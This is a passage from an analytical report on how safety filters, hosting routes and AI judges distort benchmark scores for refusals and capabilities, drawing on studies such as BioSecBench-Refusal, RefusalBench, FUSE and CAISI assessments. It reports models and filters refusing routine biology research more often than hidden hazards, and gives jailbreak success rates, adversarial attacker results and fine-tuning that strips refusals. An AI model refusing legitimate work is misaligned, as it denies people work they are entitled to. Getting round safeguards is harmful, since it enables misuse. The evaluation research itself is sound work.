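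Comparisons over time are the hardest, because the filter, the substitute and the benchmark can all change while the model's name stays the same. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its index at launch. A week later, while the model was suspended, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 60 on version 4.1 of the index. A changed filter can't explain that drop, because outsiders couldn't use the model then. By September the firm listed Fable 5 at 62. That rise could have come from another revision of the index, a new run with a different filter, or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

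Agents' Last Exam will have a similar problem, since Sun and colleagues designed its pool of tasks to grow. To follow one model over time, an evaluator should keep a fixed set of questions and include some on topics that the filter ignores. If the score falls only on sensitive topics, the filter is the likely cause. When Mercor retested Fable 5 in July, the model's results on office work barely changed, which made it unlikely that the model had become weaker overall.

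### A record for one item

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by saving a short record for every item and calculating the scores afterwards. They have no agreed format for the record. The table below is a synthesis, filled in for an invented run of the virus question, whose correct answer is C. The last column shows which fields evaluators or their software already use and which are only proposals.

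| Field | Entry for the invented run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected response | Capability test; the model should answer | Proposed |
| Outcome class | Filter block | In use: Wintermute and colleagues separate blocks, model refusals, technical failures and attempts |
| Stage of the block | Before any output | Reported for groups of runs; proposed for every item |
| Provider's reason code | "bio" | In use: Inspect logs it unless a fallback model answers |
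| Answering model | None at first; Opus 4.8 when resent separately, answer C | In use: Inspect logs it |
| Retries and rewordings | One retry with the same wording, also blocked; no rewordings | Retries in use: Yang and colleagues report theirs; rewordings proposed |
| Access tier | Ordinary API account, no filters lifted | Sometimes disclosed; proposed as a standard field |
| Date and filter version | June 10, 2026; launch filter, exact version unknown | Dates in use; filter version proposed |
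| Evaluation software | The evaluator's own script, version 1.4; automatic retries off | Proposed for every item |

The first field follows a recommendation in the newsletter tairc. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues that evaluators should decide what kind of response they expect before they score the model. Otherwise they may be tempted to call the same block a failure in one report and good judgement in another. The piece also recommends separating safety refusals from cases where a system lacks the evidence to answer or leaves the decision to a human official.

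The outcome classes should include "no output, cause unknown". Future AGI's detector counts an empty response as a refusal, while Wintermute and colleagues counted it as not blocked. Evaluators could instead report the unknown cases separately and show how much the result would change under either assumption.

The stage at which a block occurs matters most in long tasks. LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff helped to create BioSecBench-Refusal, tested Fable 5.1 on several sets of biology tasks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of these sets, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Typically, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before such a block. An evaluator could examine that partial work for signs of what the model can do, whereas a block before any output, as in the invented run,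 leaves nothing to examine.

Recording the test date along with the filter version is useful because providers don't always announce a version number. The date alone can show, for example, whether a test of Fable 5 could have been affected by the hidden safeguard on AI development or by the visible one that Anthropic replaced it with.

This record shows how the item counts under each convention. It gets zero in the blocked-as-failure score, is excluded from the answered-only score, and counts as correct in the fallback score because Opus 4.8 chose C. For the whole test, evaluators should publish four counts, preferably by topic: all items, blocked items, items the tested model passed without a block, and blocked items the substitute passed. Readers can then calculate all three scores and the worst-case bounds.

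Publishing every record would be risky for some tests. A list of dangerous biology prompts, marked to show which wordings got past the filter, would help people evade it. Wintermute and colleagues released only two example tasks and kept the full set under restricted access. Evaluators with similar material could publish the counts and give the complete records only to auditors and the provider.

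## When a safety benchmark counts refusals, whose refusals are they?

A filter block usually lowers a model's score on a capability test but raises it on a safety test, because safety evaluators give credit for refusing harmful requests and a block looks like a refusal. A model can therefore get a good safety score for blocks that came from a separate classifier. Some of the counted refusals may also come from a cloud company that hosts the model, or from an AI judge that mistook a long answer for a refusal.

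### Routine biology and concealed hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal counts filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Its 61 routine tasks often contain alarming words. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The 46 red-team tasks contain a concealed hazard but avoid such words.

When the agents simply had to do the tasks, total refusal rates across the 16 pairings of model and software ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Filters caused most of the refusals. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%, or about 7% of the runs the filter let through.

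Pairings that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because a provider that is strict about biology in general would refuse more of both kinds whatever its filter reacted to. Stronger evidence is that harmless tasks with alarming words drew more refusals than dangerous tasks with plain words. That gap widened as the tasks involved organisms that need stricter laboratory containment, at least up to the third of the four standard levels.

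A filter can block a run before the model has examined the attached data, so nobody learns whether the model would have spotted the hazard. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs on concealed hazards. The filter blocks 40, and the model declines 10 and carries out the other 50. A benchmark that counts every refusal would report a 50% refusal rate. Without the filter, the model might have caught between 10% and 50% of the hazards, depending on what it would have done in the 40 blocked runs. It declined 10 of the 60 unblocked runs (17%), but that is a fair estimate of its ability to spot hazards only if the blocked tasks were typical.

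Wintermute and colleagues got a partial view of the models' own judgement by asking them to decide whether each task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards this way, compared with 13% when they had to do the tasks. The researchers treat this as only a tentative sign that reasoning helps, because so few runs got past the filters. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20% in one pairing, so asking a model to look for danger may have made it more suspicious of all tasks without making it much better at identifying the dangerous ones.

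### Is it the model or the access route?

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and varies how dangerous its subject is. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. In one set, every prompt asks for a plan to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the "dual-use" version (research that could help or harm). The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026, and AI judges classified the answers.

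Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. The last column of this table is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate, which the researchers use to measure how well a system tells dual-use prompts from benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 23.4 |
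| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would look safest in a ranking by refusals, but it refused harmless prompts almost as often as risky ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap between its refusal rates for risky and harmless prompts, though it ranked seventh for total refusals.

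The gap depends on which prompts a system ought to refuse. Even the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't clearly right. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly aim at harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these in 96% of attempts. It refused the dual-use prompts in only 17% of attempts and gave a hedged or incomplete answer in another 64%. The online *RefusalBench* leaderboard calculates the gap from the openly harmful prompts, which gives Gemini a gap of 92 points, compared with only 13 when the dual-use prompts are used instead.

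After adjusting for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's Claude models than for the others. The uncertainty is large (roughly 6 to 78 times on the more cautious calculation), but the difference is clear. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the researcher and the answer, including any filters, and not to the model's weights alone.

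Their method automatically assigned the reason code "safety_policy" to responses marked as content-filtered, without showing them to the judges. This weakens one of their arguments, which is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had this code, as one would expect from a filter with a few standard replies. Much of the uniformity may come from the coding rule. The content-filter mark is better evidence, since every Anthropic refusal on the 15 openly harmful prompts had it.

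A follow-up experiment provides stronger support. The researchers tested 36 of the prompts under four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version told the model to refuse when in doubt. Under that version, Amazon's Nova Pro, which had refused almost nothing, refused 86.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, but it was already refusing nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more informative because it had room to refuse more. It refused 41.7% of the benign requests under the original instructions and the same 41.7% when told to refuse when in doubt. We would expect this if nearly all the refusals came from a filter that the instructions barely affect.

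The results for different Claude versions also suggest a filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same majority outcome over five attempts on all 141 prompts. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to agree on every prompt, but a shared filter could easily produce this result. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, which Weidener and colleagues call a step backwards in calibration. If the filter did most of the refusing, Anthropic may have put a stricter filter on Opus 4.7 without making the model more cautious. The leaderboard lists the later Opus 4.8 as refusing 57% of benign prompts, down from 77%, and a change in the filter could explain that improvement too.

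The filter apparently reacted to more than dangerous names. On ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This complicates Wintermute and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that what the user would get from the task also matters. Neither study changed individual words to see which ones triggered a block.

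Kimi K2.6's refusals are much harder to attribute. Weidener and colleagues tested their models through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter (a service that passes requests to many hosts) and Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but don't say which they used for Kimi. Anthropic doesn't serve Kimi, which leaves OpenRouter and Bedrock, and the researchers describe content-filter responses from both. The refusals could therefore come from Kimi's training, from a filter that Moonshot runs or from one that a host added. A crude filter could explain Kimi's nearly flat refusal rate, but so could an overcautious model. Sending the same prompts through a different host would help settle the question.

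The researchers also cite Kimi as evidence that a provider's country doesn't predict refusals. Kimi refused the most, while another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, refused almost nothing. But if an American host was blocking Kimi's answers, we can learn little about the two Chinese developers from that comparison.

Judges can also produce false refusals. In the follow-up experiment, one of the three AI judges labelled 58% of the responses it read as "non-responsive", including long technical answers. DeepSeek R1's apparent refusal rate without a system prompt was 93.3% when the researchers counted non-responses as refusals and 15.0% when they left non-responses out.

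### When silence counts as safety

Besides its knowledge questions, FUSE put the same 12 commercial models through a defence test. In each of 298 scenarios, an AI attacker puts increasing pressure on the model over five rounds. A judge scores how well the model resisted, from 0 to 100, and a round with no reply gets almost full marks.

This rule matters a lot for recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 78.6% of rounds, Opus 4.5 in 78.5% and Opus 4 in 67.8%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, 15% for GPT-5.4 and less than 3% for each of the other seven models. Jin and colleagues infer that a filter removed the replies. The timing is consistent with this, because Anthropic introduced its output filter with the Claude 4 models, and the older Claude 3 Haiku returned nothing in only 0.7% of rounds. The researchers call these drops "silent" because no error message came with them, though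 the stop reason may have contained a label that the researchers didn't check.

To see how much the missing replies raised the scores, Jin and colleagues also scored only the scenarios in which every round had a reply. Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, while Opus 4.5's barely changed, from 99.6 to 98.8. This suggests that Opus 4.5 defended very well when the filter didn't block its replies, while Opus 4 did not. But these scores cover only 76 scenarios for Opus 4 and 37 for Opus 4.5, and the filter may have let those through because they were milder.

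A separate test asks each model 200 single questions and scores how complete and usable its answers are, again from 0 to 100. Jin and colleagues combine this severity score with the share of questions that got an answer:

expected harm = share of questions answered × average severity of the answers

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 77% of the questions, with an average severity of 75.67. Its expected harm is 0.77 × 75.67 = 58.27, the lowest of the 12 models. But it refused only 3.5% of the questions in words, and the other 19.5% got empty responses. The researchers recalculated its expected harm, assuming it would have answered those 19.5% with its usual severity. This gives 0.965 × 75.67 = 73.02, which is only the seventh lowest.

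| Model | Refused in words | Empty | Severity | Expected harm if empty replies count as safe | Expected harm if the model had answered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 75.67 | 58.27 | 73.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 77.96 | 63.93 | 77.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 72.80 | 64.06 | 66.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 75.24 | 66.96 | 66.96 |

Opus 4.8 moves even further, from third lowest to highest of the 12, and GPT-5.5 becomes the lowest. The ranking therefore depends on whether models get credit for their providers' filters.

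The second calculation is still a guess about what the unfiltered model would do. Opus 4.5 might have refused all the blocked questions itself, in which case 58.27 would be right for the model too. Or it might have answered every one of them at the maximum severity of 100, which would raise the score by 19.5 points to 77.77.

The severity scores are also rough. The AI judge rated answers about 18 points higher than three human experts did, and was especially harsh on GPT models compared with other AI judges. Three-quarters of the questions came from tests of laboratory safety and protocols, so a full answer to many of them would probably do little harm. The scores are more useful for showing how empty replies can change a ranking than for measuring how dangerous any model is.

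### Refusals by image models

Whether the model or the filter refuses can also depend on what the user asks the system to produce. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images on 6,802 cases. Many combine inputs that look harmless separately, such as two innocent pictures and an instruction to merge them into something violent. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the researchers distinguished system-level refusals, where the service returned an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model wrote that it wouldn't help.

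On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's came from the system. On image tasks, the system issued every refusal for both models. A high refusal rate on text tasks is therefore some evidence that GPT-5 itself is cautious, but a high rate on image tasks is not. The difference between text and image tasks may be partly due to the interface, since a service that returns either a picture or an error gives the model no way to decline in words.

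The system-level blocks let through more harmful content on image tasks than on text. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 6.2% of the plain text cases, compared with 26.4% when it had to make an image from a text description and 34.8% when it had to combine images.

### Agents that look safe because they can't act

A system can also avoid harm because it can't cause it. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap matters for safety. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page. The agent should ask before paying rather than tap the subscribe button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but it hasn't shown any judgement.

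AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, so a test that measured only harm would rate it 90.5% harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score slightly worse, at 89.6%. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases, and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. AutoGLM took neither action in the remaining 71.5%.

Tang and colleagues then removed the screenshots in a subset of the cases. Because the agents could no longer see the screen, the average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0% and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, which made the agents look safer.

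Lee and colleagues found something similar in the open model Show-o, which gave harmful answers in 15.5% of the plain text cases. Its more capable successor, Show-o2, did so in 54.1%. The researchers suspect that a different underlying language model explains part of the increase, so Show-o may have looked safer only partly because it was less capable.

A safety benchmark can credit a model with judgement it hasn't shown, either because a filter blocked the request or because the agent tapped the screen to no effect. The filter's protection is likely to last longer because it can keep blocking requests as the model improves, while a clumsy agent may become dangerous as soon as its developer trains it to find the right button.

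### How much credit should a filter get?

Some would object that a filter is a real safeguard and deserves the credit. Someone who asks for instructions to make a toxin doesn't get them, whether a classifier or the model stops the request. A provider can also update a filter without retraining the model.

This is a good argument for crediting the deployed system. A high block rate supports the claim that people who send those requests by that route, on that date, will usually get nothing. If the test includes a persistent attacker, as FUSE does, the result also shows that the system can withstand at least that much pressure.

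The argument doesn't support claims about the model. A blocked request isn't evidence that the model recognised a hazard, that its training made it cautious, or that a newer version has better values than an older one. It also doesn't show how the same weights will behave elsewhere because, as Jin and colleagues point out, providers can switch filters off or configure them differently for different customers.

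Even the deployed system shouldn't get credit for every block. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so evaluators need to include harmless ones. Many of the systems in BioSecBench-Refusal blocked legitimate research more often than concealed hazards. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, because a public chatbot may need stricter limits than a service for verified scientists. But a system that refuses routine tasks more often than hazardous ones is hard to defend for either the public or verified scientists.

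## Why do tests through an API and tests on downloaded weights disagree?

The same model can give different results when tested through an API and when tested on downloaded weights. An evaluator using an API tests whatever the provider is running on its servers that day, including any safety filters, while an evaluator who downloads the weights tests a fixed file and chooses the settings. Comparisons between models often mix the two methods, because outsiders can test closed models only through an API but can run open-weight models themselves.

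Suppose two models are equally capable and equally safe, but an evaluator tests one through a filtered API and the other locally. Because blocking tends to lower capability scores and raise safety scores, the filter alone would make the local model look more capable and less safe.

### What differs between the routes

| Difference | Through an API | On downloaded weights | Effect on the API result |
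|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's filter | Usually on | Absent unless the evaluator adds one | Lower capability scores, more refusals |
| Hidden instructions | The provider may add some | The evaluator writes them all | Could go either way |
| Updates | The provider can change the model or filter without notice | The file stays the same | Scores drift in either direction |
| Hosting company | May add its own filter or change settings | The evaluator is the host | More refusals if it filters; otherwise unclear |
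| Numerical precision | The host chooses it and may not disclose it | The evaluator chooses it | Low precision tends to reduce capability scores |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Only what the provider allows | Unrestricted | May miss abilities that more training would bring out |
| Internal activity | Hidden | Open to inspection | Score unchanged, but harder to explain |

Hidden instructions have no predictable effect because they can serve many purposes. An instruction to be careful with medical questions would probably make a model refuse more often, while advice on using a search tool could raise its scores. An evaluator who runs downloaded weights avoids unknown instructions, but may leave out helpful ones that the developer normally supplies.

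The last row matters when an evaluator wants to know why a model did badly. With the weights, researchers can record the model's internal calculations as it answers and look for signs of information that the answer leaves out. These methods are still unreliable, but API users normally can't try them.

An evaluator can also test an open-weight model through an API, since many companies rent out access to such models. The evaluator then can't be sure which filters, instructions and settings the company uses, even though the weights are public.

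### One open model by both routes

The most direct way to measure these effects is to send the same prompts to one open model through an API and to a downloaded copy of it. Gao and colleagues did this in their audit of commercial Llama services, but they measured whether the replies differed, not how much a benchmark score would change.

There is also some indirect evidence about Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly every biology prompt when Weidener and colleagues reached it through a hosting service. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filter, as a comparison model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, and that the other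 Chinese models answered them even more often.

If Kimi was among those other models, as CAISI's description of its setup suggests, it refused more than any American model when tested through a host but less than all of them when tested on its downloaded weights. That would make a filter a more likely explanation for Kimi's refusals than cautious training. But the two studies used different prompts and grading, so only a test with matched prompts could settle the question.

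### Why local results are easier to repeat and explain

A downloaded file doesn't change, so an evaluator can rerun a test on the same model a year later. Other people can repeat the test if the evaluator publishes the version, precision, prompts and settings. An API provider may have changed the filter or withdrawn the model in the meantime.

Local tests also narrow down the cause of a result. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models used weights run locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, listed censorship among the risks the evaluation found. A filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't have affected a local copy, so the censorship must have come from the model itself.

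Evaluators still need to check that they set up the local copy properly. When CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. It did the same for GLM-5.2, with a mathematics contest as a second check. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. Reproducing the published scores gave some assurance that the lower precision had not lowered performance much.

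These checks can rule out the choice between API and downloaded weights as the cause of a disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put it about eight months behind. A faulty local copy probably wasn't the reason, since CAISI had matched DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. The two used different benchmarks, and V4 Pro did worse on some that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a private programming test.

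Local results can still vary, even with the same weights. In early July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test. Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed it at 24% in a joint assessment. Chance or a change in the setup could explain the difference.

API results can be consistent too, at least when the filters are off. Anthropic measured Opus 4.8 at 40% on ExploitBench without its safeguards, and CAISI got 38.1%, also with the filters disabled. The large swings in Claude scores described earlier came mostly from the filters rather than from sending requests over a network.

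### How a local test can understate capability

Removing the provider's filter brings a test closer to measuring underlying capability, but the model may still refuse because of its training. CAISI left this training in place in every model it tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test the model's safeguards. Refusal training therefore probably had little effect on its ExploitBench score, but it might greatly lower the model's score on a test whose tasks stated a harmful purpose.

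A poor setup can also lower a score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's prompt, which specified a fixed format for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest-style problems, and the four other models scored between 97.1% and 100%. A five-point drop would have moved GLM-5.2 from the middle of that group to last place, with no change in its mathematical ability.

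Agent tests depend even more on the setup, because the evaluator supplies the tools and decides how long the model can work. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the agent software and the limit on tokens. These differences affect scores for closed models too, so access to weights is not enough to make evaluators' results agree.

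Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. People with the weights can remove a model's refusals and train it to do a dangerous task better. An evaluator worried about that has to estimate what a capable misuser could achieve after changing the model.

OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, the researchers thought gpt-oss might slightly extend what open models could do. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

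This kind of test is better suited to a release decision than an ordinary benchmark, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. However, it shows only what one team achieved with its own methods and budget. A later team with better training data or tools might get further. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, although outsiders can try to repeat the work on the published weights, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

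### How government evaluators handle the two routes

CAISI used different configurations for different questions in its GLM-5.2 assessment:

| Purpose of the test | Closed American models | Open-weight Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | API, provider's filters off | CAISI's own servers, no filter |
| Safeguards and resistance to hijacking | API, public filters on | CAISI's own servers, no filter |

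The capability tests compared models under similar filter conditions. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7%, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 21.4%. An evaluator with ordinary accounts might have found the opposite ranking. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5's public filters flagged almost every ExploitBench run, so GLM-5.2 could easily beat Fable 5 if blocked runs counted as failures.

Safety filters that lower closed models' scores can also distort estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the closed model Opus 4.6, released that February. If filters had lowered the closed models' scores, the lag would have looked shorter than it was, and governments would have underestimated how long they have before an ability seen in closed models appears in an open one.

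CAISI deliberately ran its safeguard tests under different conditions to match how the public would use each model. It tested American models with their filters on, and Chinese models as they would be if somebody ran the downloaded weights on their own hardware. It warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards and security. A company that uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service therefore can't assume that CAISI's findings apply to that service.

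Evaluators lose some of the advantages of open weights if they have to test a model before its weights are out. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. According to NIST, Z.ai also released its next model, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights. This may therefore become a regular problem.

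### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models. The index depends heavily on how each model is accessed. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers.

The index combines five tests. Four are adapted from public benchmarks, including *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which contains 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. The firm built the fifth to test whether models still refuse a request when it is disguised in common ways. The first version covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, to avoid arguments about what a model should refuse.

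Each model gets a refusal rate on harmful requests and a compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index averages the two, with more weight on the refusal rate. A system that refused everything would lose points for refusing the harmless requests.

A filter can still change the result a great deal. Suppose a model running locally refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and answers 95 of 100 harmless ones. Its developer also offers it through an API, with a filter that blocks 20 of the 30 harmful requests and 5 of the 95 harmless ones that the model would have answered. The refusal rate rises to 90% and the compliance rate falls to 90%. If refusals counted twice as much as compliance (a ratio invented for this example), the score would be 78 for the local version and 90 for the API version. Both versions use the same model weights, so the whole 12-point gap comes from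 the filter.

Artificial Analysis defends its design as a simulation of how a "motivated actor" could use each model. This is a strong argument, because someone who wants to misuse a closed model has to get past the provider's filter, while someone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out. Testing both without filters would ignore a real obstacle to misuse, and testing both with filters would assume that people who misuse open models add filters to them.

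The design is less suited to the index's other stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose models. A bank using an open model will probably access it through a host with filters, or add its own. The index could rank that model well below a closed competitor even if the bank's finished system would be just as safe. For this purpose, the firm would need to test the open model behind a typical filter.

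The index also can't show which developer trained its model more carefully, because a closed model may rank well due to a good classifier, while an open model is ranked only on its own refusals. Artificial Analysis helps by separating the API's refusals from the model's, but this doesn't show how the model would have handled the requests that the API stopped.

The simulation may also overstate the safety of open models. A misuser who is motivated enough to run a large model locally might also remove its refusal behaviour, in which case a high refusal score would mean little protection. CAISI similarly says that its own results give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model, because it tried only prompts. The index is therefore most informative about misusers who will download a model and disguise their requests but won't modify the weights.

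### Other comparisons of open and closed models

Several companies have reported that open models are much easier to misuse. For *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) sent a range of models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never got past Claude's. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

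These large differences matter to anyone who has to defend a network, but they don't show how much of the closed models' advantage comes from training and how much from filters. Headlines can easily obscure that distinction. For example, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst. Readers might conclude that open models have worse judgement, when some of the gap may be due to a missing classifier.

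Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) tried to separate the models' behavior from the providers' filters by excluding any prompt that a provider had blocked before the model saw it. The firm Superagent carried out the study for Ubicloud, a cloud company, and compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models, all through APIs. On fixed public tests, Claude scored 95 out of 100, Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored about 94, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 79. The researchers then used an AI attacker that adapted to each model's weaknesses. Claude's score fell to 90, while the three open models' scores fell to between 35 and 58. These second scores are rough because they rest on only about 12 attempts for each model in each category.

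The researchers suggested that Claude held up better because Anthropic's API wraps the weights in a "safety stack", though they acknowledged that they had measured only the gap, not its cause. Their evidence only partly supports this explanation. They gave no credit for provider blocks, so an input filter shouldn't have raised Claude's score directly. In one example, Claude detected a malicious instruction hidden in a document, explained in its reasoning why it would ignore it, and warned the user, which looks like the model's own judgement. Training probably also explains some of the 15-point gap between DeepSeek and the other two open models on the fixed tests, since Anthropic's filters weren't involved.

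Filtered systems don't always look safer than open models, either. When Lee and colleagues asked models to combine several pictures into a harmful one, GPT-5 did so in 34.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 43.5%, even though both services block some image requests. Three open models, OmniGen2, Nexus-GEN and UniWorld-V1, produced harmful images in 26% to 29% of cases. As with Show-o, the lower rates may reflect weaker ability, in this case at combining pictures.

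## Who can test a model with its filters turned off?

Only the provider can switch off the filter on a closed model, so an outside evaluator needs the provider's permission to test the unfiltered model. Most evaluators don't have it, but CAISI did when it tested the capabilities of American models for its GLM-5.2 assessment.

Companies give some outsiders special access through researcher access programmes, which differ in what they remove:

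- **Testing before release.** A few invited organisations may get the model with its filters off, or a helpful-only version.
- **Access for vetted professionals.** People who pass a background check get fewer blocks in one field, such as cybersecurity.
- **Support for academics.** Scientists get free credits or cheap subscriptions, usually with the filters still on.

### Invited evaluators

The outside testers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR's results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's engineers at AI research. According to Anthropic, the UK institute tested the model's hacking skills and also tried to break the safeguards meant to contain them. An evaluator needs the filters off to measure hacking skills and on to test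 the safeguards.

The terms of access vary from one model to the next. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that outside evaluators get inconsistent access, information they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

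Companies can also limit what these evaluators publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements and redactions for sensitive material, such as a working method for bypassing a filter. They also suggest audit trails that record what each evaluator did. Redactions keep dangerous details from spreading, but they can also stop readers from checking how an evaluator reached a conclusion. Even so, the UK institute has published results from tests with the safeguards off.

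### Fewer filters for security professionals

Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models by default, but professionals can apply for an exception through its Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October. The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Mythos 5.2. The terms in this table come from Anthropic's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

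| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

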